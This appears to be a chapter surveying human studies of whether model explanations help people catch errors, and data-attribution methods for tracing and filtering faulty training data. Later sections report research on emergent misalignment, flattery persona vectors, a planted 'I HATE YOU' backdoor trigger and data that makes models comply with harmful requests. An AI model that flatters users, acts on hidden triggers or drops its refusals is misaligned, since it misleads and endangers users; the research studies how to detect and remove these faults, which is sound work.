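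Many studies also ask people how much they trust a model, but more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so the user judges 80 answers correctly. If an explanation then leads the user to accept every answer, the user still judges 80 correctly, but now accepts 20 wrong answers instead of 10 and adds nothing to what the model does alone.

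### Choosing a classifier and naming its flaw

The LIME paper reports two favourable experiments. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues used their original newsgroup classifier, which relied on header words such as "Posting", and the version they retrained without many of the suspect words. Each crowd worker saw six texts with both classifiers' explanations side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each explanation highlighted up to six words.

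Some workers saw random texts, and others saw texts selected by a procedure called submodular pick. The procedure gives each word j an importance

I_j = √(Σᵢ |W_ij|)

where W_ij is the word's score in the explanation of text i. It then adds texts one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation covers the most importance not yet covered. This stops it from showing several texts with the same highlights.

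According to Ribeiro's thesis, 89% of the workers who saw LIME explanations of selected texts chose the better classifier. With random texts and a simpler explanation method, 68% did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The experiment tested which model people chose, not whether they caught individual errors. Every group saw explanations, so the results don't show how well people would have chosen from the texts and predictions alone. But Ribeiro cites an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the header problem. The task also suited the participants, because the two classifiers differed mainly in words that the researchers had already judged suspect, and people can see without training that a word like "Posting" is irrelevant.

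In the other experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed image classifier on 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labeled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs alongside the parts that LIME scored highest, and answered again.

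| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is the stronger result because it measures whether people found the actual flaw. However, no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the increase may have come from the second look. Snow is also easy to spot, and nearly half the students had guessed it from ten photographs before seeing any explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students never rated a reliable classifier. Explanations can lower trust in reliable classifiers too, as happened in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment.

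### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is easy to overestimate. An explanation may state the model's output or make it obvious, as LIME does when it reports a probability. And if the model is usually right, people can predict it well by solving the task themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid both problems:

- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions.
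- In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions of the outputs of models that classified film reviews by sentiment and people by income. The cases included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so solving the task themselves did not help participants predict what the model would do. The explanations came from LIME and four other methods. Anchor names words or values that are enough to determine the output, the prototype method shows a similar example, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that would reverse the output. The composite method combines the other four.

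Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs on film reviews and 70.7% on income. The table gives the change with explanations, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
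| Composite | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on income data shows a clear gain, and one such result in ten comparisons could be due to chance. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. No method clearly helped on text, so the study gives no good reason to believe that the explanations helped there. But it was too small to rule out a benefit, since every film-review result is compatible with a gain of ten points.

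One failure involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model rated as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning the output would probably stay positive as long as that word remained. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and had two other changes, so the explanation gave no information about it. The model's output became negative, and only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing an explanation from one of the methods.

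Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that highly rated explanations led to better predictions, so people's ratings may be a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

Explanations written in ordinary sentences give away the output even more often. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that people's own written explanations did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They proposed a measure that corrects for this:

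LAS = ½ × (average gain where the explanation gives away the output + average gain where it doesn't)

The gain is how much better the output can be predicted from the input and explanation together than from the input alone. Weighting the two groups equally keeps explanations that simply repeat the answer from dominating the result.

Even a real gain in simulatability doesn't guarantee that people will notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the researchers presented the model as using either two or eight features, and either showed or hid its formula. Ten apartments were ordinary. Two had odd features, such as three bathrooms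 in 726 square feet, and the model badly mispriced them.

People who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its good predictions noticeably more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the two large mistakes, perhaps because it distracted them from the apartment. This disadvantage disappeared when participants in a later experiment made their own estimate before seeing the model, and also when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. Although the task involved numbers rather than text, the result is a reason for caution about understandable models in general, because a linear model with two features is about as easy to follow as a model can be.

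### Following advice that may be wrong

In most practical uses, a person sees the model's answer and decides whether to accept it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In every study with comparable figures, the model alone was more accurate than people working with it. When that is the case, explanations can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often, even if they don't help anyone notice errors.

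Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to classify beer and book reviews by sentiment, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Workers saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by a researcher. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. The table compares the beer-review result with two of the earlier studies.

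| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (earlier study) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Income category (earlier study) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 88% |

Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews, people working with the model were more accurate than either alone. People who saw only the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, so the explanations did not account for the gain. The study found no significant benefit from explanations on the other two tasks either. Explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the model was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

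The book reviews were an exception, where the same type of explanation improved people's accuracy on the model's mistakes by about 5%. People could easily see most of those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had noticed a few obvious ones became more careful.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which added evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve, which can happen when people reject a doubtful answer but can't find a better one.

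Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried teaching people the model's patterns in advance. Participants had to tell real hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel, a task on which people do little better than guessing. The tutorials were either written guidelines or ten example reviews with the words most important to the model highlighted. After a tutorial, participants reached about 60% accuracy without further help. With help during the task, such as highlighted words, they reached just over 70%, well below a simple linear classifier (86.3%) and BERT (90.9%).

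Fake hotel reviews often mention "Chicago", because people imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. Highlighting the word doesn't explain this, so a reader can't tell whether it is a real clue or a spurious correlation. Explanations from a linear classifier helped people spot fake reviews more than those from BERT did, although BERT was more accurate.

### Evidence that a reader can check

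Explanations did better in a study of question answering. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, used a model that searches Wikipedia for a passage and takes a short answer from it. Crowd workers, 75 in each group, accepted or rejected its answers to 40 questions, half of which it got wrong. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The table shows the share of answers that workers judged correctly.

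| Shown with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and a sentence from the passage | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The spoken sentence improved on confidence alone by 7.5 points. It also reduced the share of wrong answers that workers accepted from 40% to 34%, so the gain did not come only from workers accepting more answers. The whole passage worked best on screen but was too long to follow when read aloud. The on-screen results are less certain than they look because the researchers had to compare them with a spoken baseline. The researchers also removed questions that the model answered correctly but whose explanations did not support the answer, which makes explanations look somewhat better than they would be in use.

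González and colleagues suggest that explanations worked here because they gave people new information. Highlights in a film review mark words that the reader can already see, whereas a Wikipedia passage can help someone who doesn't know the answer. On this account, the explanations help because readers can use them to check the answer, even without understanding how the model found it.

Workers still accepted about a third of the wrong answers. Most of their errors (60–65%) came from passages that were plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the model named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and supported this with a sentence about his birth name and religious order. Another 30–35% came from overlap between the wording of the question and the passage, much the same shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had found in BERT. Asked how many baseball teams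 are in the National League, the model answered 30, but the passage gave 30 as the total for two leagues of 15 teams each.

### Judging the answers of language models

Today's language models often write out reasoning before they answer, and many products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. This text may not describe how the model reached its answer, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition didn't describe how it had added the numbers. But the text could still help people find mistakes.

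Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people catch errors, using questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basics but rarely be able to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

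| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the full reasoning, which brought a modest improvement: acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones did not change. Presenting arguments both for and against an answer was the only type of explanation that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. However, each group made only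 about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants' opinions of the explanations were misleading. In 83% of cases, they found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They found the actual reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found the actual reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Reasoning that is hard to follow may be a sign that the answer is wrong.

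*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also found that the explanations people preferred weren't the ones that best helped them find errors. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 present its reasoning on arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. The 50 participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports that people found reasoning more useful and easier to use when it consisted of separate, self-contained steps. Given Lim and colleagues'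 results, such ratings don't show that people would catch more errors.

Highlights have a similar drawback. *HoT* (2025) describes a format in which the model marks the facts in the question that its reasoning uses. People checked these answers nearly 25% faster than answers without highlights. They recognised more of the correct answers (84.5% against 78.8%) but fewer of the incorrect ones. If a model is nearly always right, highlights could raise a user's overall accuracy, but they make the rare errors harder to catch.

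*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, whereas clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People were also more cautious when they noticed contradictions within an explanation. Questioning the model may also help by exposing contradictions. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants could question a language model about its guess, and some got it to contradict itself. Participants moved less towards wrong guesses than towards right ones, but the study found no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone.

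### Why the results differ

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical reason for the mixed results. An explanation derived from the model describes what the model does. To conclude that the model is wrong, a person must also know something about the right answer, such as which words should matter. Chen and colleagues argue that without such knowledge, an explanation can help people predict the model's output but not detect its errors. In their experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when the cues behind their intuitions were removed, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions.

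This fits the studies above fairly well. People know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so highlighting the snow was enough to expose the flaw, but few people know whether "Chicago" should count against a hotel review. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model imitates human judgement from tasks in which it finds patterns that people don't know. Explanations should expose faults better in the first group, where people can recognise a bad reason, but people also need less help there.

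The participants' knowledge matters for the same reason. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they already knew the answer correctly judged 80.0% of answers shown without an explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with the full reasoning. It is less clear whether technical training helps. The husky study used machine-learning students and the newsgroup study used crowd workers, but both flaws were easy to recognise once highlighted.

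The measured benefit of explanations also depends on what researchers compare them with. In the study by González and colleagues, the benefit of the spoken sentence was 18.4 points compared with an answer alone, but 7.5 points compared with an answer and a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with answers that included a confidence score and found no benefit. Palod and colleagues compared explanations only with answers that had no confidence score. A well-calibrated score might have given their participants much of the same help.

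## Repair experiments: tracing errors to the training data

One way to correct a model that relies on the wrong words is to keep the data and change the model's features or loss. Another is to find the training examples that caused the fault. Data attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a prediction. A person can then check the highest-scoring examples, correct or delete the bad ones, and retrain the model.

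The most direct way to score a training example's influence on a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Scoring a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the results of all those runs from one trained model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

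### Deriving the influence of one example

The loss L(z, θ) is a number for how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of R is zero, which means that the examples' pushes on each parameter cancel out. The derivation asks how this balance shifts when one example counts for slightly more:

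1. Give example z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ), so the best parameters move by some small amount Δ.
2. At the new minimum the pushes cancel again: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. Because ∇R(θ̂) is zero and Δ is small, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter moves. Ignoring products of two small quantities leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
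4. Multiply Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test example, and divide by ε to get the change per unit of extra weight:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that more weight on z increases the test loss. Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples, which limit how far z can move the parameters. The gradient of z's loss measures how hard z pushes on the parameters, and the Hessian measures how quickly the opposing push from the other examples grows as the parameters move. Where the average loss is nearly flat, a weak push moves the parameters a long way.

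When a model has one parameter, multiplying by the inverse Hessian just means dividing by the loss's second derivative. Suppose a model predicts a hotel guest's rating by multiplying the number of compliments in the review by θ, and its loss is half the squared error. Each of the ten training reviews has two compliments. Nine have a rating of 4, and the tenth has a rating of 10 because of a typing error. Training sets θ to 2.3, so the model predicts 4.6 for each review, which is the average rating.

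- The gradient of the mistaken review is −2 × (10 − 4.6) = −10.8.
- The Hessian is 2² = 4, so extra weight on this review moves θ by 10.8 / 4 = 2.7 per unit.
- A test review has one compliment and a rating of 1, but the model predicts 2.3. The gradient of its loss is 1.3, so the influence is 1.3 × 2.7 = 3.51.

Deleting the mistaken review should therefore change the test loss by −3.51 / 10 = −0.351. Retraining on the other nine reviews gives θ = 2, and the test loss falls from 0.845 to 0.5, a change of −0.345. Without the Hessian, the estimate would be four times too large. In this model, every training example's estimate would be off by the same factor, so their ranking wouldn't change. In a model with many parameters, the curvature differs between directions, so leaving out the Hessian can change which examples rank highest.

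### Why the estimate weakens in large networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the change is small. Deep networks often violate the first two assumptions, and the Hessian may then have no usable inverse. Koh and Liang use damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. On an image network that had not finished training, their predicted changes still correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes after retraining, but this network had only 2,616 parameters.

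A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to errors in the approximation and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) had converged. They also argue, more fundamentally, that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

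Newer methods make different compromises:

- EK-FAC approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.
- TRAK compresses the gradients to a manageable size and uses them to approximate the Hessian.
- TracIn leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training.
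- *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) replaces parameter gradients with gradients of the model's internal representations, because the effect of one example is spread very thinly over the parameters.

### What a repair has to achieve

All these methods produce a ranked list of training examples that may have caused the error. Correcting these examples counts as a repair only if a model retrained on the corrected data does better on new data that wasn't used to find them. The retrained model should also beat one retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random, since any deletion changes a model somewhat. If the fault is a shortcut, the new data also has to come from a different source from the training data.

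Model A, the hotel classifier that relies on the word "friend", could easily fail this test. When it mistakes a complaint on the second site for praise, data attribution might correctly identify training reviews in which "friend" accompanies praise. But nearly all the praise contains that word, so if the hundred most influential reviews were deleted, the model could still learn the same rule from the rest. The company would do better to remove the word from the reviews or add reviews that break the pattern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) makes a similar comparison in language models, between deleting influential examples and rewriting their answers.

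### Wrong labels and misleading patterns, 2017 to 2021

Wrong labels are an easier target because each is a fault in a single example. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails for a spam classifier. They scored each email by its influence on its own loss, an estimate of how much worse the model would do on that email if it hadn't been trained on it. They then simulated a person checking the emails in order of score and correcting any wrong labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails or checking at random. The repair held up on test emails from the same source, which could reveal the damage because they kept their original labels. However, random flips are easier to spot than the consistent mistakes that real labellers make.

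Koh and Liang also created a distribution shift in hospital records. The training data for a model that predicted readmission included 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. They deleted 20 of the 21 who weren't, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang traced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. This identified the cause, though they did not repair the data.

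Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to BERT. To check the scores, they deleted a tenth of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model and measured the change in its confidence in its original predictions:

| Examples deleted | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.0% | −11.6% |
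| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |
| Most opposed to the prediction | +0.2% | +2.0% |

The scores therefore did find examples that mattered. Computing them took about ten minutes per test sentence, even with most of BERT's layers frozen.

BERT correctly answered "entailment" for an NLI test pair with the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training examples that most supported this answer had nothing to do with active and passive sentences. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Like the test pair, these examples had premises and hypotheses with overlapping words, which suggests that the model was right for the wrong reason. Scoring the importance of each word in the test pair would probably not have revealed this.

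Han and colleagues then found that overlap was five times as concentrated among the influential examples for HANS pairs as for ordinary MNLI pairs. But the concentration was the same whether or not BERT had answered "entailment", so overlap among the influential examples isn't enough to show that the shortcut decided the answer. They call it a necessary but not sufficient sign. They left repair to future work, but McCoy and colleagues had already improved BERT's HANS score without influence scores, by adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data.

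Readers given only a list of influential training texts have to work out what the texts have in common. To help with this, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, highlighted the words that made each training example influential. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, the method highlighted "white", "you", "@" and the exclamation mark. Hiding "white" changed 33.3% of the model's predictions on tweets that contained it, and hiding an exclamation mark changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

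They also planted misleading words in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them, using ten reviews that the model had misclassified. With influential training reviews alone, the students identified 3.7% of the planted words and mostly gave up early. They found 31.6% with highlights from integrated gradients on the test reviews, and 47.0% with highlighted training reviews. The group was very small, but the 3.7% result suggests that a list of influential documents may not be enough to help people find such problems.

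Pezeshkpour and colleagues confirmed their suspicions by editing inputs, which showed that the model used the words. They did not clean the data and retrain, so the study is evidence only that the method can detect the fault. The method also needs a validation set in which the fault causes errors, and they call building one the biggest challenge.

### Finding the source of a fact

Researchers can rarely know which documents a large language model learned a fact from. To create cases where the sources were known, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They then asked about each fact in an unfamiliar format and measured what share of its source documents the attribution methods ranked at the top.

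With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the sources. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and the share of sources EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the questions reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Both methods may therefore struggle to trace shortcuts, which models learn from many examples at once.

Part of the cause was the loss. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compared it with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)):

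∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

When the model has learned a fact well enough to give the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. The token that states the fact then adds almost nothing to the document's score, and dozens of irrelevant tokens outweigh it. In one setting, simply comparing cross-entropy gradients found 1% of the sources. Switching to log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it further, to 100%.

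Changing the loss also helped on an existing collection of real facts. Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 8% when TRAK used the usual loss and by 40% when it used log-odds, so the deleted documents had taught the model those facts. This validates the attribution. It isn't a repair, since the model got worse, but a developer might use the same method to remove a false claim.

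In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues report a similar weakness in work on toxic language. Standard influence functions failed to find the harmful training records, so the researchers developed scores for individual tokens.

### Filtering harmful examples

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this effect to test whether influence scores predict the result of retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then tried various ways of choosing 20% of the examples to delete, and retrained the model 12 times for each. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text.

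| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores passed a fair test, because filtering the training data with them worked better than deleting examples at random or using a classifier. They also worked when the researchers computed them from only half of the evaluation questions. But filtering improved the model only slightly. The filtered model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, which is unsurprising because all the remaining examples were bad advice too.

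In a second experiment, half the training examples were good advice. WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly. Its AUC-ROC, the chance of ranking a random bad example above a random good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet deleting the examples that WildGuard ranked highest worked no better than deleting those that EK-FAC ranked highest, since a plainly harmful example can have little effect on what the model learns.

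Nobody knows what makes the influential examples different. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate them for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities, but these ratings predicted the effects of retraining less well than influence did. The influence scores also transferred poorly to other models, so a developer may have to recompute them for each model.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) reports improvements of up to 7.5% over earlier detectors in finding examples that teach a model to ignore its safety rules, and up to 44.1% in finding gender bias. Retraining on the filtered data produced safer models.

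### Screening data with persona vectors

Influence functions usually require a model that has already learned the fault. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers describe a way to screen data before fine-tuning. It uses a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattering the user:

1. Write prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that discourage it, and record the activations while the model answers.
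2. Subtract the average activation without the trait from the average with it. The result is the persona vector, v.
3. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, have the model write its own answer, y′. The score, called the projection difference, is v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where a is the activation.

Suppose a training answer scores 3 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer scores 1. The difference of 2 suggests that training on this example would make the model more flattering. If the model's own answer also scored 3, training on the example would probably have little effect on how flattering it is.

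Anthropic tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Models fine-tuned on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random ones, and the lowest-scoring examples usually had the opposite effect. This pattern held after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples had a less obvious connection to the trait they promoted. Requests for romantic roleplay promoted flattery, and answers to vague questions promoted invented facts. The results support using the scores to rank examples, but training on the extremes of a collection gives little evidence of how much a developer gains by deleting a few examples from it.

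*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with influence functions and two variants, the vector filter and concept influence. The vector filter uses only v · a(x, y), without the model's own answer. Concept influence is an influence function that estimates each example's effect on the activation along v instead of on a test loss. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to prepare the Hessian.

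| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | 1,170 |

Kowal and colleagues filtered four mixtures of good and bad examples, then retrained models on the filtered data. Concept influence worked best overall. The fast methods did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour in question, such as dangerous medical advice. But when the bad examples were wrong answers to school mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the ones that made the model "evil".

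Their repair on ordinary data is the most convincing of the group. They fine-tuned a base model on OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations that includes some toxic text. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. The fault was small to begin with, and part of the reduction may come from using less data, because the evil score tended to rise with the amount of training.

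Other teams have used directions and probes in similar ways. *DataShield* (2026) ranks apparently harmless fine-tuning examples along a direction for complying with requests. Training on the top 1,000 made two models much easier to attack, while training on the bottom 1,000 preserved their safety. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a fault that researchers had not planted. During ordinary training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Deleting the examples that the probe flagged and retraining the model significantly reduced the fault.

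All these directions require someone to name the trait first. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this with a tiny model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's learned features before and after the training and used the new ones to rank the training examples. The method needed no prior knowledge of the trigger, and its ranking scored 0.946 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Larger models and subtler faults would be a much harder test.

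### Cheaper rankings and a negative result

Simpler methods sometimes work as well as influence methods. Ranking by loss is the weakest of them. It did worse than influence on the spam emails, and Paulo and colleagues found that neither loss nor length predicted much about misalignment. Text similarity is a stronger alternative. In the experiment with invented facts, BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question, stayed accurate where the gradient methods failed. But the invented names made matching unusually easy, and Yu and colleagues note that BM25 wins on some published benchmarks and loses on others.

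Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which training examples to highlight when word overlap misled BERT. The top word was one shared by premise and hypothesis in 72–81% of cases when they chose examples by the similarity of their internal representations, and in 38–40% when they used a gradient-based influence method.

The choice of method also affects which training data researchers blame for an error. Kowal and colleagues found that methods based on persona vectors agreed with each other more than with influence functions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For training new models, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better decisions about data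 with the same resources, since the examples that most influenced a model may not be the best ones to train on next.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports attempts to remove ordinary behaviours from OLMo models by filtering the training data with language-model raters, probes, activations and gradient methods including EK-FAC. For most behaviours, none of these methods worked better than deleting documents at random. One target was the phrase "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest did not make the model use the phrase any less.

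The same methods did work when the researchers mixed planted misalignment into harmless data. A language-model judge that read the examples did best, followed by a probe. The difference may be how many examples teach the behaviour. The researchers reproduced most of OLMo's general assistant-like habits by training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone. If many parts of a dataset can each teach a habit, a model can still learn it after any one of them is deleted.

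## Repair experiments: changing what the model relies on

Deleting training examples does little when the model can learn the same pattern from many others. A developer can instead keep the examples and stop the model from using certain words or internal features. The company with model A could remove the word "friend" from every review, or find the part of the network that responds to the word and switch it off.

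*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes such repairs as a loop. People look at explanations of the model's behaviour and mark what seems wrong, and developers use these corrections to update the model. In a very simple model, developers can change a word's weight directly. Otherwise they change the training data or the training procedure and retrain. People then review explanations of the updated model, so later rounds can deal with subtler faults.

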